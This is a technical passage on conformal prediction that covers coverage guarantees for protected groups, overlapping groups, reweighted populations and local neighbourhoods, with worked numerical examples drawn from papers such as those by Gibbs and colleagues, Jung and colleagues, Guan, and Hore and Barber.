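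Romano and colleagues define groups by legally protected characteristics such as race or sex, and call coverage of at least 1−α in every such group *equalized coverage*. In their example, a neural network predicted how much medical care a person uses, on a logarithmic scale, using data from a 2016 survey of 15,656 people in the United States. The target coverage was 90%. With the residual score and one threshold for everyone, coverage averaged 92.0% for non-white people and 87.1% for white people over 40 random splits of the data. Using a separate threshold for each group gave 90.4% and 90.2%.

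The intervals then averaged 2.74 in length for non-white people and 3.15 for white people, compared with 2.91 for everyone under the single threshold. One could regard this difference as unfair in itself. Romano and colleagues reply that it shows how much less certain the model's predictions are for one group, and that this should prompt the user to collect more data or find better variables.

Separate calibration does not require separate models. In the survey, one network trained on both groups gave slightly shorter intervals than a separate network for each group. The choice of score also mattered. With a score based on estimated quantiles, even a single threshold gave nearly equal coverage in the two groups (90.5% and 89.4%), though without a guarantee for each group.

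The method requires each person's group as an input, but some laws forbid decision-makers to use protected characteristics. Romano and colleagues argue that this information can be necessary for equal treatment. They cite risk scores in criminal justice, which can overestimate the risk that women will reoffend if sex is left out of the calculation.

Equal coverage between groups is also only one notion of fairness. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes equal coverage for people from different groups who have the same true answer, and finds that this is generally incompatible with equal coverage between the groups as a whole. Suppose coverage is 95% for people who need little care and 70% for those who need a lot, whatever their group. If 80% of one group and 60% of another need little care, coverage is 90% in the first group and 85% in the second.

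A group average can hide a subgroup with low coverage, just as a population average can. Suppose younger women, older women, younger men and older men each make up a quarter of the patients. Coverage is 100% for younger women and older men, but 80% for older women and younger men. Coverage is then 90% among women, among men, among younger patients and among older patients, so checking it by sex and by age separately would not reveal the 80% coverage for older women and younger men.

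The doctor could make each combination of characteristics its own category, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 categories. Even if patients were spread evenly across them, nine per category would require 9,216 calibration patients, and 100 per category would require 102,400. Methods for overlapping groups avoid dividing the data this finely.

### Checking for uneven coverage

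To estimate coverage in a group, a user can count how many prediction sets contain the true answer on test cases that played no part in training or calibration. If true coverage is 90%, the 95% margin of error with m test cases is about 1.96 √(0.9 × 0.1 / m). A margin of three percentage points therefore requires

m = 1.96² × 0.09 / 0.03² ≈ 384

test cases from that group. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, this means a random test sample of about 38,400.

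If a user tests twenty groups that each have exactly 90% coverage, on average one coverage estimate will fall outside its margin of error. The test also measures coverage for one calibration set, whereas the guarantee averages over calibration sets. With 100 calibration examples in a group, a true coverage of 87% for one such set is only one standard deviation below the target and does not contradict the guarantee.

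When no groups are known in advance, the user can search for regions with poor coverage. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, use worst-slab coverage, which they describe as the lowest observed coverage among separate strata of the input space. Picking the lowest of many estimates makes coverage look worse than it is. With 20 strata of 100 test cases each and true coverage of 90% in every stratum, the lowest estimate would typically be about 84%. Fresh test cases from the stratum with the lowest estimate can show whether its coverage is really low.

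Their own framework estimates where coverage is low. It fits a conformal method on half of the data and applies it to the other half, recording whether each prediction set contains the true answer. It then trains a second model to predict this outcome from the input, adjusts the model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, and averages the results over five random splits. Its main summary is the mean distance between estimated coverage and the target, which can be divided into shortfalls and excess. In the example of steady and variable patients with a common interval, the true value would be about 10 percentage points, half from shortfalls and half from excess.

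Zhou and colleagues tested the framework in four kinds of simulation, where they could calculate the true coverage at each input. They used it to rank nine methods for constructing intervals, and its rankings agreed well with the true ones, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 means an identical order. They also applied it to nine real datasets. In one, a record of hourly bicycle rentals, split conformal prediction with the residual score had overall coverage close to its 90% target but covered too few cases during commuting hours. Scores that adapt to the local noise reduced this shortfall. A user could also treat commuting hours as a separate category, provided that the new thresholds come from data not used to find the problem.

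The second model can be wrong. In a simulation with nonlinear relationships, logistic regression was too simple to detect where coverage failed, and the rankings became much worse. Zhou and colleagues recommend more flexible models and at least about 800 cases for standard regression problems. On the real datasets, the average discrepancy between estimated and observed coverage was typically below one percentage point. But this comparison groups cases by their estimated coverage, so a model that estimated 90% for every input would also pass if overall coverage were 90%. The proof that the framework works with enough data assumes that the second model's error approaches zero at every input.

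Without such an assumption, no finite test can certify coverage at every input. Suppose a test uses 10,000 cases and has a 95% chance of approving a method whose coverage is 90% at every input. If the answers are changed in a region with probability 0.000001 so that the prediction sets there always miss, there is still a 99% chance that none of the test cases come from that region. The test therefore still has at least a 94% chance of approving the method.

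Even common failures can go undetected. Suppose no input occurs twice. A test then cannot distinguish 90% coverage at every input from full coverage at 90% of inputs and none at the rest, if the uncovered inputs are scattered among the others. To tell these two situations apart, the user needs repeated cases with the same input or must assume that similar inputs have similar coverage.

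## Coverage over overlapping groups and reweighted populations

If a doctor wants 90% coverage among women and also among older patients, computing one threshold per group gives older women two thresholds. Using the larger one, as in the algorithm by Barber and colleagues, covers both groups but makes many intervals longer than necessary. A regression can instead assign each patient a single threshold that gives 90% coverage in every group. It also gives coverage in populations where some kinds of patient are more common than in the calibration data.

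### Conditional coverage as a set of averages

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, begin by rewriting conditional coverage. Let 1{covered} equal 1 if the prediction set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise. Coverage is exactly 1−α at almost every input if and only if

E[ f(Xₙ₊₁) · ( 1{covered} − (1−α) ) ] = 0 for every function f of the input.

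To see why, let e(x) be the coverage at x minus the target 1−α. The expectation is then the average of f(X)e(X). If e is zero at almost every input, this average is zero for any f. If the average is zero for every f, it is zero for f = e, so the average of e(X)² is zero and e is zero almost everywhere.

No useful method can satisfy this condition for all functions, but a user can require it for a smaller class. If the class contains only constants, the condition is marginal coverage. If f equals 1 on a group and 0 elsewhere, the condition is coverage in that group. Any non-negative f describes a reweighted population, in which each input x occurs f(x)/E[f(X)] times as often as before and the relation between input and answer stays the same. The condition then means that coverage in the reweighted population is 1−α.

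If the coverage condition holds for several functions, it also holds for every weighted sum of them. In one simulation by Gibbs and colleagues, the input is a number between 0 and 5, and the groups are all 55 intervals with endpoints at multiples of 0.5. Ten functions, one for each interval of length 0.5, are enough for all 55 groups because every longer interval is a union of these short ones.

### Regression with the new patient included

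The method relies on the *pinball loss*, which measures how well a threshold θ fits a score S:

- (1−α)(S − θ) if S is at least θ,
- α(θ − S) if S is below θ.

With α = 0.1, a score 1 mmHg above the threshold has a loss of 0.9, and a score 1 mmHg below it has a loss of 0.1. Raising the threshold slightly lowers the total loss by 0.9 per mmHg for each score above it and increases the total by 0.1 per mmHg for each score below it. These effects balance when nine times as many scores lie below the threshold as above it, so the total loss is lowest at the 90% quantile.

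Split conformal prediction is a special case of fitting thresholds in this way. Suppose the doctor has 19 calibration scores and adds a trial score S for the new patient. The lowest threshold that minimizes the total loss over all 20 scores is the 18th smallest of the 20, and we use that one. S is no higher than this threshold exactly when it is no higher than the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores, which is the usual rule.

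Gibbs and colleagues replace the single threshold with a function of the input.

1. Before looking at the calibration scores, choose d functions of the input, such as an indicator for each group. The possible threshold functions g are all weighted sums of these d functions.
2. For a new input x and a trial score S, add the pair (x, S) to the n calibration pairs. Find the function g_S with the lowest total pinball loss over all n+1 pairs.
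3. Accept the trial score if S ≤ g_S(x), and find the largest S that passes.
4. Output every answer y whose score s(x, y) is no higher than this value.

Step 3 can use a binary search instead of fitting a new regression for every possible score, because Gibbs and colleagues prove that, apart from ties at the boundary, any score below an accepted one is also accepted. They also give a faster algorithm for a finite number of functions without a penalty. It fits one regression to the calibration data and then updates it for each new input.

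### Why the coverage is correct

Suppose the trial score is the new patient's true score Sₙ₊₁, and write ĝ for the fitted function. Since ĝ minimizes the loss, adding a tiny multiple of any function f in the class cannot reduce it. If no score lies exactly on the fitted function, the derivative of the loss in the direction of f must be zero, which gives

Σ f(Xᵢ) · ( 1{Sᵢ ≤ ĝ(Xᵢ)} − (1−α) ) = 0,

where the sum runs over all n+1 patients. The regression treats these patients identically, and they are exchangeable, so every term in the sum has the same expected value. That value must be zero. For i = n+1, the event Sᵢ ≤ ĝ(Xᵢ) means that the prediction set contains the true answer, so this is the required condition for f.

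In practice, some scores do lie exactly on the fitted function, just as the split conformal threshold equals one of the scores. These patients count as covered, which can only raise coverage when f is non-negative. If the scores have a continuous distribution at each input, a function with d free coefficients passes through at most d of them. This leads to the main theorem of Gibbs and colleagues for independent draws. For every non-negative f in the class with a positive average, coverage in the population reweighted by f is at least 1−α. With continuous scores, every f in the class also satisfies

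| E[ f(Xₙ₊₁) · ( 1{covered} − (1−α) ) ] | ≤ d/(n+1) · E[ largest |f(Xᵢ)| among the n+1 inputs ].

For a finite collection 𝒢 of groups, which may overlap in any way, every group G in the collection therefore has

1−α ≤ P( Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ ∈ G ) ≤ 1−α + |𝒢| / ((n+1) P(G)).

The lower bound needs no assumption about the scores. The upper bound is more informative when n is larger. With 20 groups and n = 2,000, coverage in a group that makes up 10% of patients can exceed the target by at most 20/(2,001 × 0.1), or about 0.10. For a target of 90%, the upper bound is therefore about 100%, which is of no use to the doctor. With n = 20,000, the excess is at most about 0.01, so the upper bound is about 91%.

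The bound is pessimistic because it allows all patients on the fitted function to belong to the same group. It also counts groups, although only the number of independent functions matters. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 20 groups, such as men, women, smokers and non-smokers, but 11 functions (a constant and one indicator per characteristic) generate them all. If each group contains half the patients, the excess at n = 2,000 is at most 1.1 percentage points. The doctor therefore does not need a separate threshold for each of the 1,024 combinations of these characteristics.

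Gibbs and colleagues also describe a randomized version that sometimes leaves out answers near the boundary of the set. Its coverage is exactly 1−α for every function in the class, whether or not the scores are continuous.

### An example with sex and age

Suppose younger men, younger women, older men and older women each make up a quarter of the patients. The model predicts every patient's average response correctly, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 3 mmHg for older women and 1 mmHg for everyone else. The doctor wants 90% coverage among women, men, younger patients and older patients. The indicator of each of these four groups is a linear combination of a constant, an indicator for women and an indicator for older patients. The table gives the interval half-width in mmHg and the coverage for three methods, all using the residual score and a large calibration set.

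| | One threshold | Largest group threshold | Regression on sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 2.65 / 99% | 1.64 / 90% | 1.31 / 81% |
| Younger women | 2.65 / 99% | 3.85 / over 99% | 2.61 / 99% |
| Older men | 2.65 / 99% | 3.85 / over 99% | 2.61 / 99% |
| Older women | 2.65 / 62% | 3.85 / 80% | 3.92 / 81% |

A single threshold gives 81% coverage among women and 99% among men. The regression gives exactly 90% coverage in all four groups, with an average half-width of 2.61 mmHg. Taking the largest group threshold gives an average half-width of 3.30 mmHg.

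But the regression covers only 81% of older women, and it lowers coverage of younger men to the same level. It can add one amount to the threshold for being a woman and another for being older, but no further amount for being both. If the doctor includes an indicator for older women, the four combinations of sex and age become separate categories, each with 90% coverage, and the average half-width falls to 2.47 mmHg.

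In the same example, the guarantee holds for some new populations but not others. Suppose another clinic has 10% younger men, 25% younger women, 25% older men and 40% older women. These groups are 0.4, 1, 1 and 1.6 times as common as in the calibration population, and these ratios are their weights. Each weight is the sum of a constant (0.4), an amount for women (0.6) and an amount for older patients (0.6), so the weights belong to the class and coverage is 90%. At a clinic where 80% of patients are women and, independently, 80% are older, the weights do not have this form, and coverage is only about 87%.

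Earlier methods for reweighted populations handle a single new population, which the user must know or estimate from unlabelled data. Gibbs and colleagues instead guarantee coverage over a whole family of reweightings, but the user must choose a family that includes the relevant one. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls this a limitation because the right family is typically unknown, and adds that the larger prediction sets may be less useful in practice.

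### Regression on the calibration data alone

A simpler method fits the regression once, without the new patient, and uses the resulting function for everyone. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) analysed this approach for overlapping groups. With probability at least 1−δ, the calibration set drawn is one that gives coverage close to 1−α in every group. The guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues holds only on average over calibration sets, so neither guarantee implies the other.

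The bound of Jung and colleagues shrinks slowly, roughly as (d log n / n)^(1/4), while the excess in the other guarantee shrinks as d/n. Their bound also requires that the distribution of scores not be too concentrated. In the earlier example, with 20 groups, a group containing 10% of the patients and n = 20,000, the permitted error is greater than 1 at δ = 0.05 even with the most favourable constants in their formula, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the permitted error to five percentage points would take about two trillion examples.

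The method works much better than this bound suggests when there are many examples per function. Jung and colleagues tested it on simulated data with ten binary characteristics, 20 overlapping groups and 15,000 calibration examples, where the noise increased with the number of characteristics present. Over 50 runs, coverage was almost exactly the 90% target in every group. A single threshold covered too few cases in the noisier groups, and using the largest group threshold covered too many in nearly every group. The results were similar for predicting income from 2018 California census data, with groups defined by race and sex.

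Gibbs and colleagues simulated harder settings, with one function for every 10 or 20 calibration examples, and found that the simpler method's coverage fell notably below the target. A threshold fitted to a few calibration scores without the new case tends to be too low for that case, which is also why split conformal prediction uses n+1 instead of n. Including the new case in the regression corrects for this, and overall coverage stayed close to the target in their simulations even with many functions. The experiments by Jung and colleagues had hundreds of examples per function, so the correction would have made little difference.

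*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes a version that includes the new case in the regression, subtracts the fitted thresholds from the scores, and applies an ordinary conformal threshold to the differences. The last two steps also guarantee marginal coverage.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Research on algorithmic fairness had already studied the same kind of condition for predicted probabilities and averages. A predictor is *multiaccurate* for a collection of groups if its errors average to zero in each of them. It is *multicalibrated* if this also holds among the members of each group who receive the same prediction. Jung and colleagues carry both ideas over to thresholds. Correct coverage in every group corresponds to multiaccuracy. The counterpart of multicalibration requires

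P( Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G, threshold at X = t ) = 1−α for every group G and threshold t.

This stricter condition rules out the coin toss that outputs either every possible answer or none. It also detects the problem in the example with sex and age, even though the class contains no indicator for older women. Among women, coverage is 81% for intervals with a half-width of 3.92 mmHg and 99% for those with a half-width of 2.61 mmHg.

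Jung and colleagues propose an algorithm for meeting this condition. It repeatedly finds the combination of group and threshold value where coverage is furthest from the target, giving more weight to common combinations, and changes the threshold for those cases. It stops when the remaining errors are small. Every change reduces the pinball loss, so the process must end. It took about 46 rounds on average in the simulation and about 11 in the California data.

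The condition holds only approximately, and the error can be larger for rare combinations of group and threshold. If the algorithm runs with tolerance a, coverage for a combination that occurs with probability p is within √(a/p) of the target. With a = 0.0001, the error is at most 10 percentage points when p is 1% and 3.2 points when p is 10%. This bound applies to the distribution on which the algorithm runs, which in practice is the calibration sample, so coverage for new cases has a further error. In the simulation, group coverage differed from 90% by up to about one point, slightly more than with the single regression.

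### Infinitely many functions

If the user chooses a much richer class, such as all smooth functions of the input, to protect against unlisted reweightings, the prediction set will generally contain every possible answer. A class with at least n+1 independent functions can generally fit all n+1 scores exactly, whatever the trial score is. Every trial score then equals its own threshold, so the method accepts it.

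Gibbs and colleagues therefore add a penalty for complicated threshold functions to the loss. In their main version, the threshold is a weighted sum of d chosen functions plus a flexible function built from a *kernel*, a measure of similarity between inputs such as K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). The penalty applies only to the flexible function and equals a constant λ times its squared norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply.

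The penalty adds a term to the first-order condition, and coverage differs from the target by a corresponding amount. For the reweighting that gives each input x′ the weight K(x, x′), and so concentrates on inputs similar to x, properties of the kernel simplify the result to

coverage ≈ 1−α − 2λ ĝ_K(x) / (average of K(x, Xᵢ) over the calibration inputs),

where ĝ_K is the flexible part of the fitted threshold. If ĝ_K(x) is positive, the data call for a higher threshold near x and the penalty has kept it from rising far enough, so coverage is too low. Suppose λ = 0.01, ĝ_K(x) = 1 and the average weight is 0.2. With a target of 90%, estimated coverage near x is then 80%. For reweightings that use only the d unpenalized functions, coverage is still at least 1−α.

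The user gets an estimate of the coverage instead of a guarantee that it reaches the target. The error of this estimate shrinks at a rate of √(d log n / n), but the proof requires assumptions about the distribution, including that the expected loss is sufficiently curved near its minimum, so the result is not distribution-free. The proof also excludes reweightings whose average weight is below a fixed level, so the estimate gives little information about neighbourhoods with almost no calibration points.

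Another version penalizes the steepest slope of the flexible part. Coverage for a non-negative weighting f is then at least 1−α − λ × (steepest slope of f)/E[f(X)], without assumptions about the distribution. A constant f has slope zero, which gives marginal coverage. The guarantee is very weak when f is a narrow peak around one input, because its slope is very steep. Gibbs and colleagues prefer kernels for real data because this version can be very conservative with more than a few input variables.

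The choice of λ and γ also matters. Gibbs and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, which is not strictly valid under their theory, but they found no harm to coverage in their experiments. *SpeedCP* (2025) speeds up the computation by tracking how the fitted function changes as λ and γ vary, and derives a similar guarantee for the selected values.

### Crime rates and cell images

Gibbs and colleagues used the penalized method to predict violent crime rates in US communities from population size, unemployment, income, racial composition and age. They used 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. The unpenalized functions were a constant and the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents.

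Weighting communities by one of these percentages gives more weight to those where a larger share of residents are of that race. Split conformal prediction reached its 90% coverage target overall but not under any of the four reweightings, while the regression reached it in all five cases. The regression also improved coverage in communities whose percentage for one race was in the top half, the top 30% or the top 10%, although the class contained no indicators for these groups.

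Age and income entered only through the penalized part. The method's estimated coverage was below the target for communities with older populations and above it for those with high incomes. For two communities the researchers examined closely, the estimates agreed well with coverage on the test data. But the reweightings around these communities were broad, each with an effective sample size of about 275, or 40% of the test set, so the agreement does not show how accurate the estimates would be for much narrower groups of similar communities.

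The second experiment used microscope images of cells to predict which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received. The images came from 51 laboratory experiments with four cell types, and slight differences between experiments affect how well a model performs. If each experiment were treated as a group, the user couldn't make predictions for an image of unknown origin. Gibbs and colleagues instead trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from each of 14 experiments, and used these probabilities as the functions in the regression.

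Split conformal prediction's coverage varied widely across experiments and cell types, while the regression's coverage was close to 90% for all of them. Using 70 summary features of the images instead of the probabilities gave nearly identical results. In both cases the guarantee applies to reweightings by the chosen functions, while the good coverage within experiments is an empirical finding.

Gibbs and colleagues enlarged the function class by adding input variables to the regression in a simulation where the answer was unrelated to the input. As they added variables, the intervals became longer and, for a fixed calibration set, the largest coverage error over the functions in the class grew. Overall coverage remained close to the target, so checking only the average would not have revealed the problem.

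### Groups that depend on the answer

The functions so far depend only on the input, so they cannot describe a group that also depends on the answer, such as women who have the disease being predicted. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) allows functions of both the input and the answer. The method is named after Wassily Kandinsky, who painted overlapping circles, in contrast to Mondrian's separate rectangles. The regression gives a threshold q(x, y) for each pair, and the prediction set contains every y with s(x, y) ≤ q(x, y). Separate thresholds for non-overlapping categories are a special case, apart from a small adjustment.

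Membership can also be fractional, which helps when the data do not record the relevant group. The user replaces the indicator for a group with the probability of belonging to it, given the input and the answer. If these probabilities are correct, coverage is close to 1−α among the actual members of the group. In practice the user has to estimate the probabilities, and the theorem does not account for errors in the estimates.

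Like Jung and colleagues, Bairaktari and colleagues fit one regression without the new case and give a guarantee for most calibration sets. With probability at least 1−δ, the coverage error in every group G is at most

(1/P(G)) · ( c√(|𝒢|/n) + |𝒢|/n + max(α, 1−α) √(2 ln(4/δ)/n) ),

where c is a constant that they do not specify. This shrinks as n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−1/4). An earlier lower bound shows that no method can improve on the order √(d/n) for the largest error over a sufficiently rich class of d functions.

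For 20 groups, P(G) = 0.1, n = 20,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the terms without c alone still add up to about 20 percentage points. If the doctor calibrated this group separately with its 2,000 examples, the standard deviation of the group's coverage would be only about 0.7 points. Bairaktari and colleagues also extend the method that includes the new case. Its average error has a bound of order d/n, but a direct implementation needs a separate regression for every candidate label.

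One experiment tested the single regression on income predictions for people from 31 US states, without giving the method each person's state at prediction time. A second model estimated the probability that a person came from each state. With 4,000 calibration examples per state and 100 repetitions, average coverage within states was closer to the target than with split conformal prediction or the largest group threshold. In one version, the prediction sets grew as the number of states increased.

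A second test concerned toxicity in comments on news articles, with 16 overlapping groups defined by eight demographic attributes and by whether the comment was toxic. With an average of more than 500 calibration examples per group, the method had the smallest average coverage error. With 250 per group, separate thresholds for toxic and non-toxic comments did better, but their error did not fall as the calibration set grew because two thresholds cannot correct differences between demographic groups.

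## Coverage near the input in question

A doctor who cannot say which groups matter can still ask for good coverage among patients who resemble the new one. *Local coverage* means coverage averaged over inputs close to a given input. Researchers call two different approaches to it "adaptive". Localized methods give more weight to calibration patients near the new one, so the threshold varies from input to input. These methods need enough nearby calibration patients. Methods with an adaptive score use one threshold for everyone, but they need an accurate model so that the score reflects how hard each patient is to predict.

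### Bins and kernel weights

Lei and Wasserman proposed the simplest localized method, which divides the input space into bins and calibrates in each bin separately. Its split version is Mondrian conformal prediction with the bins as categories, so coverage is at least 1−α on average over new inputs that fall in a given bin. They call this guarantee local validity.

They obtain conditional coverage in the limit by shrinking the bins as n grows, slowly enough that the number of examples in each bin still increases. If the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the input, all patients in a small bin have nearly the same distribution, so coverage in the bin is close to coverage at each input. At a fixed sample size, a patient at the edge of a bin shares a threshold with patients on the bin's far side but not with closer patients just across the boundary.

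Kernel weights avoid these sharp boundaries. A box kernel K(x, c) equals 1 if x is within distance h of the centre c and 0 otherwise, while a Gaussian kernel decreases gradually with distance. The number h is the *bandwidth*. For a new input x, the kernel-weighted threshold is the smallest t for which

Σ K(Xᵢ, c) over calibration examples with Sᵢ ≤ t ≥ (1−α) · [ Σ K(Xᵢ, c) over all calibration examples + K(x, c) ].

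If no t satisfies this, the threshold is infinite. When all weights are equal, it is the usual split conformal threshold.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced weighted thresholds for a new population in which the frequency of each input x changes in proportion to a known weight w(x). Suppose we know all n+1 pairs of inputs and answers but not which pair belongs to the new patient. Under exchangeability, each pair is equally likely to be the new one. In the reweighted population, pair i is the new one with probability w(Xᵢ) / Σ w(Xⱼ), so using a quantile with these weights as the threshold gives coverage of at least 1−α. They tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, resampling the test cases to change how often inputs occurred. With a 90% target, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2%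 of these cases on average, and the correctly weighted version covered 90.8%.

Setting w(x) = K(x, c) guarantees coverage of at least 1−α for a new patient drawn at random from the population around c, where each input x is weighted in proportion to K(x, c). The doctor has to fix the centre c in advance, and a different centre requires different thresholds. The guarantee holds on average over the neighbourhood and does not apply specifically to a patient exactly at c.

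### Why centring the weights on the new patient can fail

Centring the kernel on each new patient in turn can break even the marginal guarantee. *Localized Conformal Prediction* (Guan, 2021) proves that coverage can then fall arbitrarily far below the target.

In a clinical version of Guan's example, about 47% of patients are ordinary, and the model predicts their responses exactly. The others belong to ten rare types of equal size, with prediction errors spread evenly between −1 and 1 mmHg. Ordinary patients are close to everyone, while patients of a rare type are close only to each other and to ordinary patients. With a box kernel, 90% of a rare patient's neighbours are then ordinary and have a score of zero. The local 90% threshold is therefore almost zero, so the prediction intervals miss the responses of nearly all rare patients. Overall coverage is about 47%. With 100 rare types, each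 still a ninth as common as ordinary patients, it is about 8%.

This happens because ordinary patients' scores count too often. They help set the threshold for all eleven types, while a rare patient's score helps set it for only two. Averaged over new patients, an ordinary patient's score has 1.47 times its population weight, and a rare patient's score has 0.57 times. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* states the general condition for marginal coverage, which is that the weight at each fixed input, divided by its population average, must equal one on average over the choice of centre. Weights centred on the new patient violate this condition when some regions are more crowded than others.

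Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, interpret the failure differently. A threshold centred on the new patient guarantees coverage for a second patient drawn from the new patient's neighbourhood, but not for the new patient. The second patient is usually ordinary even when the new patient is rare.

Centred weights can also make coverage too high. If the bandwidth is so small that most patients have too few neighbours for a finite threshold, most prediction sets contain every possible answer.

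### Recalibration and randomization

Guan restores marginal coverage by adjusting the level of the local quantile. For each candidate answer y, the method has four steps.

1. Add the new input with the answer y to the calibration set, and compute all n+1 scores.
2. For each of the n+1 patients, weight all the scores with a kernel centred on that patient. This gives each patient a local distribution of scores.
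3. Find the lowest level ℓ at which at least a share 1−α of the patients have a score no higher than the ℓ-quantile of their own local distribution.
4. Keep y if the new patient's score is no higher than the ℓ-quantile of the new patient's local distribution.

These steps treat all n+1 patients alike, so the true answer passes with probability at least 1−α. In the clinic, ℓ rises from 90% to about 98%. The intervals then cover all ordinary patients and 81% of rare ones, which gives 90% overall. Guan also found an algorithm that gives the same intervals, apart from endpoints, without trying every answer. Given the kernel values, it takes on the order of n log n operations.

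This guarantee averages over all new inputs, as in ordinary split conformal prediction. Guan proves results about conditional coverage only under smoothness assumptions, and Hore and Barber point out that the method has no known distribution-free guarantee of coverage within neighbourhoods.

Their own method, randomly localized conformal prediction, moves the centre of the kernel.

1. Draw a random centre c near the new input. With a box kernel, c is uniform over the ball of radius h around the new input.
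2. Compute the kernel-weighted threshold with centre c.
3. Output every answer whose score is no higher than this threshold.

By Bayes' rule, the distribution of the new input given c is the population distribution reweighted by the kernel around c. The weights in step 2 match this distribution exactly, so for every possible centre, coverage is at least 1−α on average over the inputs that could have led to it. Marginal coverage follows. In the clinic, if the centre is equally likely to be any type close to the patient, coverage is again 90% overall and 81% for rare patients.

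In *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, Barber and Tibshirani (2025) fit these arguments into one framework. Each method reveals some information about the data and assigns probabilities to what remains hidden. We can think of ordinary conformal prediction as revealing the n+1 pairs without their order. The weighted method reveals the same information but assigns unequal probabilities, and the randomized method also reveals the centre.

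Randomization has a practical drawback. Two patients with identical records can receive different intervals, because the method draws a new centre each time.

### Guarantees for all balls at once

Hore and Barber also prove a guarantee for sets of inputs that the user has not chosen in advance. Take a ball of radius r and a box kernel with a bandwidth h of at most r/2. Coverage among the inputs in the ball is at least

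1 − α − (share of the ball's inputs that lie within 2h of its surface).

A centre deep inside the ball can only have come from an input in the ball, so average coverage for such centres is correct. A centre near the surface can come from an input on either side, and the misses could all fall on the inputs inside. Only inputs within 2h of the surface can produce such a centre, so only this outer shell of the ball can reduce the guarantee.

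If inputs are spread evenly over the ball, the shell contains a fraction 1 − (1 − 2h/r)ᵈ of them in d dimensions. With h = r/20 and a 90% target, the guaranteed coverage is 71% in two dimensions and 25% in ten. In two dimensions, h must be about r/79 to reduce the loss to five percentage points. A neighbourhood of this radius contains about one in 6,200 of the ball's inputs, so the ball must contain about 56,000 calibration examples for the neighbourhood to contain nine. Calibrating separately for one ball chosen in advance avoids this loss and needs only nine examples in that ball.

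The loss allows for the worst case, and actual coverage can be much better. The loss also makes the result consistent with the earlier theorem about balls in high dimensions. Under that theorem, intervals must be very wide for coverage to reach 1−α in every large ball, but the randomized method only guarantees a lower level, which is much lower in high dimensions.

### Neighbours in high dimensions

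Suppose 10,000 calibration inputs are distributed uniformly in a d-dimensional cube with side length 1. A neighbourhood that is a smaller cube with side length 0.2 contains 10,000 × 0.2ᵈ inputs on average. The last column of the table gives the side length a neighbourhood needs to contain 100 inputs on average.

| Dimensions | Inputs in a neighbourhood of side 0.2 | Side needed for 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
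| 2 | 400 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.63 |

A 90% target requires at least nine equally weighted neighbours for a finite threshold. In five dimensions, a neighbourhood of side 0.2 therefore gives an infinite threshold for more than 99% of new inputs. In ten dimensions, a neighbourhood with 100 inputs spans 63% of the range of every variable, so many of those inputs are not close to its centre. The problem is less severe if the inputs lie near a surface with fewer dimensions, because the number of neighbours then depends on that surface's dimension.

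When the weights wᵢ are unequal, the *effective sample size*, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², is a common measure of how much data the threshold uses. In an experiment on aircraft noise, Tibshirani and colleagues compared the weighted method with ordinary split conformal prediction on unshifted data, with the ordinary method's calibration set reduced to the effective sample size. Coverage varied between random splits by about the same amount for both methods, so weighting affected this variability about as much as discarding examples did.

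Guan chooses the bandwidth on the training data by minimizing the average length of finite intervals plus a penalty for unstable lengths, with a limit on how many intervals are infinite. In a simulation of 95% intervals with one input variable x, noise proportional to √|x| and 1,000 calibration examples, the smallest bandwidth tried made 29% of the intervals infinite, while the chosen bandwidth made only 1% infinite. With the chosen bandwidth, the finite intervals had an average length of 3.15, compared with 4.26 for a single threshold.

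### The choice of distance

Localized methods assume that patients who are close under the chosen distance are similarly hard to predict. In the earlier example of steady and variable patients, if the distance uses only age and weight, and neither is related to a patient's type, every neighbourhood contains both types in equal numbers. With plenty of data, everyone then gets the same half-width as with a single threshold, and coverage of variable patients stays at 80% however small the neighbourhood is. The guarantee still holds because it applies to average coverage over the neighbourhood.

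Changing the units can alter the result. If the records give age in years and weight in grams, two patients whose weights differ by one kilogram are 1,000 units apart, so weight almost entirely determines who counts as a neighbour.

Guan recommends a distance that emphasizes the directions in which the distribution of scores changes most. The distance in Guan's experiments has three parts, all learned from the training data. The first compares the estimated spread of the scores at two inputs, the second measures distance in the directions where this spread varies most, and the third measures distance in all other directions. If the estimated spread is wrong, marginal coverage is unaffected, but the neighbourhoods may mix easy and hard cases.

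For images and texts, the distance is usually between *embeddings*, the vectors that a trained model computes from its inputs. An embedding that groups texts by topic may place an easy question next to a hard one on the same topic. A coverage guarantee for this neighbourhood would hold only on average across the two questions, so guaranteeing good coverage for the hard one would require a further assumption about the embedding.

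### Scores that reflect local difficulty

With an adaptive score, the doctor does not need neighbours at calibration time. If we divide each residual by the correct standard deviation, the score has the same distribution for steady and variable patients, so a single threshold of 1.64 is right for both. Multiplying this threshold by each type's standard deviation gives the half-widths needed for 90% coverage, which are 1.64 mmHg for steady patients and 4.93 mmHg for variable ones.

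An incorrect scale leaves marginal coverage intact but makes coverage uneven again. If the model estimates the standard deviation for variable patients as 2 mmHg instead of 3, the threshold rises to about 2.09, which gives 96% coverage for steady patients and 84% for variable ones.

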